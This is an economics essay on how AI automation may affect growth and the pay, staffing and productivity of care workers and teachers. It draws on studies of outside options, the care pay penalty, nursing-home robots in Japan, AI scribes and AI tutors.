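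Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, including running a kindergarten classroom and helping an old person with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks made up 5% of the economy and machines became infinitely productive at the other 95%, output would be about 3.6 times as high. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

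They also simulated how long this might take. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. For about 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually take over all tasks or never manage the last 3%. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and explode around 2060, once machines had taken over the last human tasks.

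These numbers rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly each industry had automated its tasks, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this minimum falls to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported. The slower simulation also assumes that AI will spread through office work no faster than earlier machines did, which looks doubtful after the past year's progress.

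*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, leaves out rules that restrict automation and the way buyers combine goods that are easy to automate with goods that are not. Including these factors could make the model's Baumol effects more severe.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks, which economists take far more seriously than AI researchers do. In an earlier post, he argues that an economy could be transformed even if growth were slow. He imagines a country that produces only houses and computer code, in which AI multiplies the code but not the houses. Code becomes so cheap that it makes up almost none of total spending, so its growth hardly counts in the official total, and measured growth falls to zero although people have far more code than before.

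How much better off they are depends again on the elasticity. In Coey's simplest version, people want houses and code only in equal numbers. Half the workers start in each sector and nearly all end up building houses, so people get at most twice as many houses as before. With the same starting point, unlimited code would make people four times as well off at an elasticity of 0.5 and about a thousand times as well off at 0.9. Nobody knows the elasticity for an economy with very capable AI, and it could change as inventors find new substitutes.

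*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) disputes the limit itself. It considers a world in which artificial general intelligence can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. It separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which growth does not require. As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work, growth comes to depend on how fast computing expands, and the labour share of national output falls towards zero. People may keep some of the supplementary work, for which Fortune (2026) gives the examples of hospitality, customer support, and arts and crafts.

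In that world, the price of care would have a ceiling, because wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a machine could do an hour of an aide's work for $15, a family would pay $40 only if it wanted a person. Restrepo differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly over whether machines will ever be able to look after a confused patient at night. If they can, the price of human care will depend on how many families still insist on a person.

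## What sets the pay of care workers and teachers

Baumol's model assumes that workers can move freely, so care employers have to match the pay in other jobs. In practice, care workers are less mobile. Some could not get a better-paid job, some would not want one, and some live in towns where the factory has closed. A care employer therefore has to match only a worker's outside option, the best other job open to her. Technology can make that job pay better or remove it, so it can raise or lower care workers' pay.

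### How other jobs set a floor under care pay

Suppose an aide could apply for a warehouse job that pays $18 an hour. She has a 90% chance of getting it, and otherwise she could earn about $10 an hour from odd jobs. Her outside option is then worth 0.9 × $18 + 0.1 × $10, or $17.20 an hour, almost exactly the American median wage for aides. If her agency paid much less, she would do better to leave.

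| What happens at the warehouse | Its hourly pay | Her chance of a job there | Value of her outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $18 | 90% | $17.20 |
| Better tools make each worker more productive | $20 | 90% | $19.00 |
| Robots take over much of the work | $18 | 60% | $14.80 |

If better tools raise warehouse pay, the care agency has to pay its worker about 10% more for the same hour of care, as Baumol predicted. If robots replace many of the warehouse workers, the agency could cut her pay by 14% before she had a reason to leave, although in some states the minimum wage would prevent that. Output per warehouse worker rises in both cases, but her pay rises only if the warehouse is still hiring and shares some of the increase with its staff.

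Layoffs in other industries also affect aides who never thought of leaving, because more people apply for their jobs. Suppose an insurance office closes in a town with 1,000 aides earning $17.21 an hour, and 10% more people want care work at any given wage. If each 1% fall in pay leads 2% of would-be aides to drop out and families and agencies to buy 0.5% more care, pay has to fall by 4%, or 69 cents an hour, to $16.52 before the number of willing workers matches the number of jobs. The town then has 20 more care jobs. Autor and Dorn found that service pay rose despite this kind of influx, which implies that demand for services grew more than the supply of workers.

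The example assumes that the price of care can change, but public programmes often fix it. If a programme pays an agency $26 an hour and the agency needs $9 for supervision, travel and insurance, it can pay aides at most $17. When the warehouse raises its pay to $20, the agency loses aides and some clients go without care. When the warehouse closes, the agency fills its vacancies at the old wage. Where governments set the rates, a change in the other jobs open to aides may therefore affect staffing long before it affects pay.

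### The rise in low pay after 2020

The American labour market after the pandemic offers a test of the first half of this account, because employers were short of staff and low-paid workers had unusually good alternatives. *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, finds that pay grew much faster near the bottom than near the top. This reversed about a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Low-paid workers gained most in states where employers had the most trouble hiring.

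The gains went mainly to young people without degrees who changed employers. These workers also became quicker to quit when their employer paid less than others did. That suggests many employers had previously been able to underpay their staff without losing them, and that pay rose more because employers had to compete for workers than because a waiter or shop assistant produced more in an hour.

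Low-paid workers seem to have stopped catching up. Since early 2023, advertised pay has risen much more slowly in low-paid jobs than in well-paid ones. The median wage for aides rose 2.6%, from about $16.78 an hour in 2024 to $17.21 in 2025, which is close to inflation. Low-paid workers have probably kept much of their real gain from 2020 to 2022, but as job growth has slowed, they have fewer other jobs to move to, and care employers no longer have to keep raising pay to retain staff.

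### Nursing homes in recessions

Recessions remove jobs in shops, restaurants and factories, while the number of frail people who need a nursing home stays about the same. If nursing homes compete with those employers for workers, their staffing should improve when unemployment rises.

*Is the Quality of Nursing Homes Countercyclical?* uses inspection and staffing records from 2001 to 2015 to compare each nursing home with itself at times of high and low unemployment in its county. According to Georgetown University Medical Center, the records cover about 15,000 homes and two full cycles of expansion and recession. When local unemployment rose, homes had more nursing staff, lower turnover and higher retention, and inspectors found fewer breaches of care standards. Staffing levels and breaches improved mostly in for-profit homes. These may be the homes that offer least in good times, though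 the comparison does not test that explanation.

Akosa Antwi and Bowblis (2016), in *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality*, used the same swings in unemployment to estimate how much staff turnover harms nursing home residents in California. Using unemployment as an instrument isolates the part of turnover that rises and falls with the local job market. A plain comparison of homes with high and low turnover is misleading, since a strict manager might lose many nurses and still run a good home. A rise of 10 percentage points in turnover led to about 2.2 more breaches at each yearly inspection, an increase of about 19%. Without the instrument, the estimated increase was only about 1%.

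The larger estimate holds only if unemployment affects care through turnover alone. That is doubtful, because homes also had more staff when unemployment was high, and extra staff would reduce breaches even if turnover stayed the same. The 19% probably measures the combined effect of high unemployment on the workforce. Researchers still disagree about whether better staffing in homes also lowered death rates in recessions.

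These studies measure staffing and quality, so they do not show how much nursing-home pay responded. They do show that care employers and other local employers draw on the same workers. They also suggest that residents get worse care in booms, when aides can find better jobs elsewhere.

### Teachers hired in recessions

The best evidence on outside options for graduates comes from schools. Nagler, Piopiunik and West (*Weak Markets, Strong Teachers*, 2019) studied more than 30,000 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers (pupils aged about nine to eleven) in Florida's public schools between 2000 and 2009. They calculated each teacher's value added, which is how much better or worse her pupils did in state tests than their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict. They then compared teachers who had started their careers in a recession with equally experienced teachers who had started in other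 years.

Teachers who started in recessions were better at raising maths scores by 0.11 standard deviations, a measure of how widely teachers differ. That is enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. In reading the difference was 0.05. The effect on any one pupil is small, around 0.02 standard deviations of pupils' maths scores. But most people who become teachers in a recession would have done so anyway. If only one in ten joined because of the recession, those recruits must have been better than the people they kept out by about one standard deviation of teacher effectiveness.

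Nagler and colleagues attribute this to how schools pay. Schools reward ability less than most other employers do, so able graduates usually have more to gain elsewhere. Among 35,000 teachers who left Florida's public schools, those with value added one standard deviation higher earned 6–8% more in their new jobs. A recession removes many jobs outside teaching or lowers their pay, but has little effect on teaching jobs. Maths skills also raise American pay about twice as much as literacy skills do, which fits the larger effect in maths.

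Nagler and colleagues think the supply of applicants is a likelier explanation than schools hiring fewer people in recessions and choosing them more carefully, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The number of new teachers in the Florida records did not clearly follow the business cycle, and controlling for that number left the result unchanged. Head teachers also have little useful information when choosing whom to hire, because degrees and admission test scores barely predict how well a beginner will teach.

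The result rests on 40 yearly groups of new teachers, eight of which started in recessions. When Nagler and colleagues assigned recessions to years at random, they almost never found an effect as large as the real one. But teachers who started in the recessions of 1980 to 1982 were no better than average. One reason may be that good recruits leave once other employers are hiring again. Among teachers who left during the period, those who had started in recessions were better than those who had not, and the gap shrank with experience.

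A recession attracts recruits to teaching much as a pay rise would, but the school system doesn't have to fund it. Nagler and colleagues estimate that a class taught for a year by a teacher recruited in a recession gains about $13,000 in total lifetime earnings from better maths teaching. They estimate that graduates lose between $2,400 and $7,100 a year in earnings in a typical recession, so raising new teachers' pay by that amount might attract similar recruits and be worth the money. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough. A district would find it hard to raise starting pay without raising everyone's, and higher pay for existing teachers need not improve their teaching. The district would also have to pay the higher salaries now, while the $13,000 would go to the pupils years later.

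The same mechanism worked in the opposite direction over the long term. As other professions opened to women in the second half of the twentieth century, the academic record of American women entering teaching declined. Baumol expected schools to match rising pay elsewhere, but to some extent they accepted weaker applicants instead. A price index for education doesn't measure this change.

If AI reduces what graduates can earn elsewhere, schools should find it easier to recruit good teachers, and governments will face less pressure to raise their pay. The Florida results suggest that career changers would respond most, since the recession effect was smallest among people who had started teaching before the age of 25.

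### The care penalty

Outside options set a floor on pay, but they do not explain why care work pays less than other work that needs similar schooling and experience. The standard method for measuring this care penalty comes from *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2001). It counts a job as care if the worker provides a face-to-face service that develops the recipient's health, skills or emotional capacities. This definition covers aides, childcare workers, teachers, nurses, doctors, therapists and clergy.

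They used an American survey that interviewed the same young people every year, and analysed 10,670 of them from 1982 to 1993. Their equation, in simplified form, is

ln(hourly wage) = person + year + c × care + other factors

The person term is a separate constant for each individual that captures everything about her that stays the same, such as her talent or upbringing, measured or not. The care term is 1 in years when she holds a caring job and 0 otherwise, so the estimate of c comes from people who moved into or out of care. If a woman earned $10.00 an hour as a receptionist and $9.40 in a nursing home the next year, with no other relevant change, this would suggest a penalty of about 6%. The other factors include education, experience, union coverage, public employment, the mental and physical demands of the job, and the proportion of women in it.

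Both men and women earned less in care work. Most summaries put the penalty at between 5% and 10%. The equation already controls for the proportion of women in each job, so this penalty is in addition to any pay lost by working in a mostly female occupation. Women bear most of this penalty because more women than men do care work.

People rarely change jobs at random, which weakens the method. Someone who leaves a nursing home because she has found an unusually well-paid office job makes care work look worse paid than it is for the average worker. The survey also followed only people aged 35 or under. If pay rises more slowly with experience in care than elsewhere, as England and colleagues suspect, their estimate of the pay penalty is too low for the workforce as a whole.

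Other estimates are larger. In slides for the Stone Center (2020), a research centre on inequality at the City University of New York, Folbre compared essential workers in the pandemic and found that those in care services earned about 19% less than the others, after allowing for sex, education, race and other traits. At the median wage for aides, a 19% penalty would mean that similar workers elsewhere earned $21.25 an hour. But this compares different people, so some of the gap may reflect traits that the survey did not record. For aides, a figure nearer to 10% seems safer.

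The penalty is largest among higher-paid workers. In the same slides it was 23% for professionals and 17% for managers. Folbre and Smith (2017), in *The Wages of Care*, found a similar pattern in a national survey from 2015. Professionals and managers in health, education and social services earned significantly less than those in other industries, and top earners' pay was closer to that of middle and low earners. In an interview with the Stone Center (2023), Folbre said that the loss in dollars grows with a person's earnings.

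The other jobs workers could take may limit how far their pay can fall. Aides earn about as much as cleaners and waiters, and an agency that offered 20% less would soon lose most of its staff. Nurses and teachers spend years on a qualification that is worth much less outside hospitals and schools, so their employers can more easily pay them less than similar graduates earn in business.

### Do carers accept low pay because they like the work?

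Some economists argue that carers accept lower pay because they find the work rewarding, just as people demand higher pay for dangerous work. England and colleagues accept that this may be one reason for the pay penalty for care work but doubt that it is the whole explanation. Most jobs attract people who like them. Many scientists enjoy research and many managers enjoy being in charge, yet few people use that to explain their salaries.

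The satisfaction argument also depends on how much the job appeals to the least keen person an employer needs to hire. If agencies could fill every post with people who loved care work, they could pay less. Persistent vacancies and high turnover in home care suggest that they have to recruit well beyond that group, so satisfaction is unlikely to explain much of the pay aides lose. It may explain more in teaching, where far more people qualify than schools hire.

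Folbre and Smith argue that commitment also lowers pay in another way, by weakening the worker's bargaining position. An aide whose client cannot get out of bed alone will find it hard to walk out over a pay dispute, and her employer knows this. In other industries, firms that cannot watch their staff closely may pay above the going rate so that workers have something to lose by slacking. Care employers can often rely on workers' consciences instead, without paying extra.

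### Who buys care, and what they pay for

Bargaining power matters more because the people who benefit from care usually can't pay what it is worth to them. People need the most care when they are very young, ill or old, which is when they earn least, so a relative, an insurer or the state pays instead. As England and colleagues point out, carers' pay then depends on how rich those payers are and how much they are willing to give up for someone else's child or parent.

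Some of the benefit also goes to people who don't pay for it. A good teacher raises her pupils' earnings for decades, which benefits their future employers and increases tax revenue. Folbre and Smith cite an estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would add more than $250,000 to the lifetime income of her pupils. No school can charge for that gain, so the market doesn't add any of it to the teacher's pay.

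It is also hard to tell which worker produced the benefit. In Equitable Growth's *Care work as a team sport*, Folbre compares care to American football, in which it is hard to say how much each defender contributed to a win. Sales is more like baseball, which records what each batter does. A patient's recovery depends on several nurses and aides, the family and the patient. Nursing home residents may be too ill to judge the quality of their care or to move, so Folbre and Smith argue that an owner has little to lose from the poor service that comes with high turnover.

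Governments are the dominant buyers of much of this work, as employers of teachers and funders of home care. A dominant buyer can hold pay down, which economists call monopsony power. Suppose a county employs 1,000 aides at $17 an hour and would need to offer $18 to attract 100 more. It has to give everyone the raise, so the new aides add $1,800 an hour in their own wages and $1,000 in raises for the others, or $28 per new aide. If the county values an hour of care at $25, it will leave the posts empty, even though $25 is more than the $18 wage. Vacancies and low pay can therefore persist together, which would be surprising in a market with many competing buyers.

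Public buyers also face pressure that private ones can ignore. Voters can demand smaller classes, and teachers' unions can bargain with a whole state. But voters who want better-paid carers also have to vote for the taxes that fund the raise, and carers themselves are a small share of voters.

Families can also do the work themselves. If an agency charges $30 an hour, a daughter who takes home $17 saves money by cutting her own hours, at least until the lost experience damages her career. The take-home pay of relatives like her limits what many families will pay an agency, and so what the agency can pay its aides. If AI eliminates her office job, she can provide the care without giving up wages, and the family may cancel the aide. Office job losses can thus reduce demand for paid carers while increasing the number of people looking for care work.

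*Capitalism doesn't care* goes further and treats care as permanently in short supply. Societies cannot let care fail as they let a firm go bankrupt, so when neither the market nor the state provides enough of it, families do it unpaid, and most of this work has fallen to women. The paper is purely theoretical, and the shortage it describes exists only at the price that payers will accept. Registered nurses earn nearly three times as much as aides and there are 3.4 million of them, so payers can find the money when they have no cheaper alternative. England and colleagues think the history of unpaid care also matters because people who learned to expect mothers to do this work for love may regard patience and empathy as natural gifts that take no effort to acquire and need no reward.

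### Migrant workers

Many care workers in rich countries were born abroad, and the outside-option account applies especially to them. A migrant may compare an aide's wage with what she would earn in her country of origin, or she may be unable to work as a nurse because her foreign degree isn't recognized. She will then accept pay that a local worker with the same abilities would refuse. Research on the care penalty has probably missed much of this. England and colleagues used a survey that included only people already in the United States by 1979, and they note that maids and live-in nannies, especially in the Southwest, were disproportionately Latina immigrants.

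Immigration rules can directly limit which other jobs a care worker can take. Britain let care employers recruit abroad on work visas from early 2022 and closed that route to new overseas recruits in July 2025. A worker who left the employer that sponsored her visa had about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Employers have little reason to compete on pay for workers who cannot easily leave, even if nearby warehouses pay more.

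Immigration appears to have a modest effect on other workers' pay. Patricia Cortés (2008), in *The Effect of Low-Skilled Immigration on U.S. Prices*, compared American cities and found that a 10% rise in the share of less-educated immigrants in the workforce cut the price of services such as housekeeping and gardening by about 2%. Lower wages were the likely reason, and earlier immigrants' wages fell more than those of people born in the country. In care, by contrast, public programmes set many of the prices, and where they do, migrants are more likely to fill vacancies than to lower pay.

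If migration restrictions removed a tenth of would-be aides, pay would rise by about 4% and the amount of care would fall by 2%, on the assumptions used for the town with 1,000 aides. If a public programme held its rate fixed, pay would not rise at all, and clients and their relatives would bear the whole loss.

### Where exposed office workers go

Whether displaced clerks push down the pay of aides depends on how many of them take care jobs. Most have good reasons not to. At 2025 median wages, a general office clerk who became an aide would earn $4.43 an hour (20%) less, and a software developer would earn 74% less. Many would rather search longer or accept a worse office job.

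Evidence on people who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024 also supports this. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues combined a national survey of people's current and previous jobs with the government's ten-year forecasts for each occupation. They sorted occupations highly exposed to AI into growing, stable and declining. Workers left declining occupations at about the same rate as stable ones, roughly 10% a year.

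Of workers who left a declining occupation, 38% moved to another declining one. Only 30% of these moves led to an occupation with typical pay at least 5% higher, compared with 43% of moves from declining to growing occupations. Song and colleagues call this a mobility trap. Their headline figure is that workers leaving a declining occupation are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one.

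That figure is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds, from a model that adjusts for how many jobs each occupation offers and for workers' characteristics. Without those adjustments, about 28% of people leaving declining occupations entered growing ones and just over a third entered stable ones. The trap is real in the sense that most moves brought no clear gain, but more than a quarter of movers reached a growing occupation. The results do not show care jobs separately. They also measure an occupation's typical pay, so a worker who moved to a better-paid occupation but took a pay cut would count as a success.

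Licences are a small obstacle for would-be aides and a much larger one for would-be nurses and teachers. But by 2011, 45 American states let some graduates start teaching while they completed their training, and about a fifth of those finishing teacher preparation had taken this route. Licences also protect the pay of people who already hold them. Care jobs with the strictest degree and licensing rules pay more than comparable work, while those that nearly anyone can enter pay less. Making it easier for displaced graduates to become nurses or teachers would therefore help them partly at the expense of existing staff's pay.

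Location is less of a barrier to care work than to most other jobs, since every county has old people and children. In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, a report from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) put the share of American workers who live and work in the same county at about 73%. Working close to home probably matters more for people already in care work. An aide who cannot move can choose only among local employers, and if a single agency or hospital chain dominates the county, she has few ways to get a better offer.

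Some people cannot do care work because of its physical demands. A clerk in her late fifties with a bad back, for example, cannot lift clients in and out of bed. Heck and colleagues use a measure of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs, based on savings, skills, location and age. About 3.5 million Americans without a four-year degree are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to cope. They are probably the people most likely to need care jobs, but some of them are among the least able to meet the physical demands.

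Gender norms keep many men out of care work, though the work itself may appeal to more men than now do it. In a survey of doctors cited by Folbre and Smith, 72% of women and 62% of men named patients' gratitude and their relationships with patients among the things they liked most about the job. The norms should be a smaller barrier for displaced clerks, because women hold most clerical jobs. Displaced machine operators and programmers are more often men, and they would face both the norms and a larger pay cut if they moved into care.

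Clerks may therefore never become aides in large numbers, but AI could still reduce aides' pay by closing off the jobs that aides move up to. Heck and colleagues call these gateway occupations, which pay more than entry-level work, do not require a degree and lead to better jobs. For example, a cashier might become a customer service representative and then a sales representative or human resources assistant. Nearly 11 million Americans without a four-year degree work in gateway occupations that are highly exposed to AI, mostly in clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. Almost half of the routes from gateway jobs to better-paid ones are also highly exposed.

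Front-desk and call-centre jobs are highly exposed to AI but may not disappear, and AI could make some of them easier for an aide to learn. But if firms stop hiring for them, an aide earning $17.21 an hour loses one of the few nearby jobs that would have paid her a few dollars more. Her agency would then lose fewer staff and have less reason to raise pay, even if no receptionists applied to work as aides.

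## Whether technology can make care and teaching more productive

An aide's pay depends partly on how much care her employer can sell for each hour it pays her. If better tools let an agency's aides finish the same visits in 10% less time, it could raise their pay from $17 an hour to $18.89 without charging families more. Baumol thought such gains would be sporadic in sectors where productivity grows slowly. Bed sensors, note-taking software and AI tutors now make it possible to test his view.

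### What machines can do in a working day

Aides, nurses and teachers all do some mix of five kinds of work, and machines are far better at some than at others.

| Kind of work | Aide | Nurse | Teacher | What machines can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Writing up a visit | Charting, handover notes | Lesson plans, marking | Draft most of it for a person to check |
| Monitoring | Looking in on sleepers at night | Checking vital signs | Seeing who has fallen behind | Watch constantly and alert a person |
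| Physical help | Lifting, washing, dressing | Treating wounds, turning patients | Little, except with the youngest | Take some of the weight in a lift, and little else |
| Instruction | Showing a client how to use a walking frame | Explaining medicines | Teaching a class | Explain, question and correct, one learner at a time |
| Attention | Calming a frightened client | Sitting with a dying patient | Noticing an unhappy child | Hold a conversation, but not take charge of anyone |

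A tool can save no more time than the task takes. Suppose a nurse spends a quarter of her shift on records. Software that cut that time by 10% would save 2.5% of her hours. Software that did all the record-keeping would save 25%, but that gain could not be repeated. Aghion and colleagues describe the same limit for a whole economy.

### Why output is hard to measure

The obvious measure of a nursing home's productivity is the number of residents per hour worked. If a home with 60 residents cuts its staff from 20 to 18, productivity rises by 11% on this measure, whether the remaining staff find quicker ways to work or leave residents waiting. If sensors save time and the home keeps all 20 staff, who use that time to sit with residents, measured productivity doesn't change, although the residents are better off.

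Japan's Digital Agency, which publishes data on care homes, measures their productivity gains by the staffing ratio. But the agency's *Establishment of Logic Model for Improving Productivity at Nursing Care Sites* describes the aim as using the saved time for direct care and keeping staff. A home that fully achieved this aim would show no improvement in its staffing ratio.

Hoskins and van Ark (2025), in *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care*, concluded that productivity in England had fallen for a decade or more on all of the several measures they examined. That agreement makes a real decline more likely, but less so if every measure misses the same thing, such as clients becoming frailer. Teaching is a little easier to assess because pupils sit tests, though tests miss much of what parents want from a school.

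### Software that writes the notes

The best trials of AI for health care paperwork involve doctors, not aides or ward nurses. An AI scribe records the conversation with a patient and drafts the note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Doctors assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. The trial covered 72,000 patient visits, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

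UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second trial, in which 66 doctors and other clinicians received an AI scribe in three waves of 22, in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that they spent about 22 minutes a day less on documentation and felt less exhausted, and that their notes were no worse. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, reports a larger but non-randomised comparison of 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. The time savings were modest, and one of the researchers doubted that they could fully explain the changes in burnout.

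So far, clinicians seem to have kept most of the gain in the form of easier days. Twenty-two minutes might be enough for one more appointment, which would cut the cost per visit, but the trials were designed to measure documentation and well-being. The second trial also found that diagnostic codes for billing were more accurate, which could raise a clinic's income at the insurer's expense if doctors had been leaving conditions out.

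Care workers have less to gain because they write less. In slides titled *Trends in Care Technology Policy*, Japan's health ministry (2026) reports that record-keeping software saved workers in nine care facilities an average of about six minutes a shift.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidised robots for nursing homes since 2015. Its official definition of a care robot includes bed sensors that warn staff when a resident gets up, frames that help carers lift, and devices that help residents walk or bathe. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues studied 857 homes that answered a national survey in 2017 (*Robots and labor in the service sector*, 2026). About 26% had a robot, most often a monitoring one.

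Homes that buy robots tend to be larger and to have a human resources manager, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead. The economists instead used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home as an instrument, which strongly predicted which homes had them. They estimated that robots increased the number of care workers by about 28% and of nurses by 39%. Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, which about a third of managers in the sample said.

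The 28% figure is based on the number of staff, and Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours, so it may overstate the increase in labour. All the additional staff were on non-regular contracts, which are often part-time. A home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time ones would appear to have grown, even though total hours had not changed.

The homes' finances also suggest that hours rose much less than headcount. The government fixes their fees, they were already nearly full, and their revenue grew no faster with robots. A home with 42 care workers could hardly have hired 12 more on the same income unless the new ones worked short hours or took over hours from others. Without the instrument, the estimated difference in the number of care workers was only about 4%. It seems safe to say that the robots did not put care workers out of work, but it is still unclear whether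 residents got more hours of care.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) used their own surveys from 2020 and 2022, which asked how much of each task robots did. As robots did more, carers shifted their effort to what the economists call "human touch" tasks. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, they report that homes with twice as many monitoring robots had about 3% more caregivers. Bed sores and the use of restraints fell as homes adopted robots, but homes with mobility robots had more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to move about more. These are correlations, since the later surveys had no equivalent of the subsidy instrument. On this evidence, monitoring robots probably improved care, but there is little sign that they reduced its cost.

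### Care robots in 2026

By late 2025, 56.4% of Japan's residential care facilities used record software, up from 10.2% in 2022, and 47.2% used monitoring devices, up from 30.0%. Machines for hands-on work were much less common. According to the health ministry's slides, 26.2% of facilities had bathing aids, 15.8% had lifting aids and 2.2% had toileting aids. Only 2.4% of home care services had lifting aids.

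This pattern looks odd given the ministry's time measurements. Across 38 facilities, sensors saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes. A lifting device saved nine minutes of moving and lifting each time it helped a resident use the toilet, because one carer could do a job that had needed two. Used several times a shift, it would save more time than the sensors. But staff have to fetch it and fit it to the resident, and the home has to find room for it, while a sensor stays by the bed.

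A government plan from May 2026, reproduced in a later set of health ministry slides, *Promoting Productivity in Care Workplaces* (2026), sets a target of 700,000 AI robots in care by 2040. Development money goes first to recording data, serving and clearing meals, and tidying rooms, rather than to lifting, bathing and toileting. The plan also lists obstacles that better engineering alone won't remove. Nobody has settled who is liable when a robot injures a resident, and safety rules require fences or similar barriers around many robots with motors above 80 watts, which makes it difficult to use them to hold residents.

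### AI tutors and lesson plans

Instruction is easier to automate than lifting patients because it consists largely of explaining, questioning and correcting. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, ran a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson at home with a specially designed AI tutor and another in class. One group, chosen at random, used the tutor first. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and most finished in less than the hour the class took. However, these students were able and motivated, and the trial covered only two lessons.

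School pupils can use the same technology to avoid learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey and gave some of them AI help with maths practice. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm but did not raise exam scores.

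*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) found that six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot in Nigeria raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison pupils had no after-school sessions, so some of the gain may come from the extra study time. Teachers also supervised the sessions. None of the three trials tested whether a school could employ fewer adults. Schools also look after children, so a class of seven-year-olds would need an adult in charge even if they all had excellent tutors on their tablets.

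AI planning tools save teachers some time, but estimates of how much depend on how it is measured. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI every week estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (National Foundation for Educational Research, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in England. Those with ChatGPT spent 31% less time planning lessons for the classes in the trial, saving about 25 minutes a week, and reviewers saw no drop in the quality of their materials. Today's tools can probably do better than those of 2024, but METR's trial with programmers suggests that people's own estimates of the time they save are unreliable. AI can also add work, as some Danish teachers found.

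Twenty-five minutes is about 1% of a 45-hour week. Saving that time may let a teacher go home earlier or mark more carefully, but the school still needs one teacher per class, so it saves no money unless classes grow.

### Minimum staffing rules

Nursing homes have staffing rules similar to limits on class size. Japan requires at least one nurse or care worker for every three residents. Without the rule, a home on a fixed fee could save money by cutting staff, even if its residents suffered. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* uses surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes between 2020 and 2024. Homes with more staff per resident had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when a bedridden person lies too long in one position. Staffing had no clear link with the use of restraints. Good management could explain part of the link with ulcers, since a well-run home may both keep its staff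 and look after its residents.

The drawback is that the rule counts workers regardless of their equipment. A home with 60 residents needs 20 workers whether or not its sensors have made half the night rounds unnecessary. A home that falls short loses 30% of its fees. In *Special Treatment of Unavoidable Staff Shortages*, the health ministry (2026) records care providers' complaints that the cut comes so soon after a resignation that it could bankrupt them, and that they have to hire a replacement at almost any price.

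In 2024 Japan relaxed the staffing rule for one category of residential care home, allowing homes that use technology well to employ 0.9 workers for every three residents, or 18 for 60. To qualify, a home needs monitors in every room, headsets for all its care workers and software for records. It must then run a trial of at least three months at normal staffing, in which the share of carers' time spent on residents rises, total hours and overtime fall, and neither residents' well-being nor staff stress gets worse. Afterwards the home can cut staff only as far as the trial results support. Under a similar rule, rehabilitation homes can reduce night staff from 2 to an average of 1.6.

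In February 2026 the Regulatory Reform Council, which advises the government, pointed out that the test about carers' time discourages machines that shorten hands-on work, such as special showers and beds that turn residents automatically. A home that halved the time it takes to wash someone could fail the test because its staff would spend a smaller share of the day on direct care. The council wants the ministry to evaluate such machines and, if they work, to change the rule by 2030. The complaint is reasonable if residents regard being washed as a chore, but for a lonely resident the wash may include the longest conversation of the day, which the test protects.

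The relaxed minimum probably changes little in the average home. The homes it covers had 2.6 residents per worker in 2023, or about 23 workers for 60 residents, which was already above the old minimum of 20. Special nursing homes, the main type of public long-term care home, average 2.2 residents per worker, according to the health ministry's overview (2026). Most employers evidently need more staff than the law requires. The minimum matters more at night, in homes that are short of money, and when someone resigns.

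### How much of the rising cost technology could offset

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022, and its prefectures estimate that it will need 2.72 million by 2040. The government wants to cut working time in care by 20% by then. If it succeeded, about 2.18 million workers could do the work of 2.72 million, and the shortage would almost disappear.

The measured time savings are much smaller. Six minutes is 1.3% of an eight-hour shift and 17 minutes is 3.5%, and many care homes already have the devices that produce these savings. Meanwhile, Japan's care workforce fell by 28,000 in fiscal 2023, and there were about four vacancies for every applicant, according to Asia News Network's *Nursing care workers in Japan fall to 2.13 million*.

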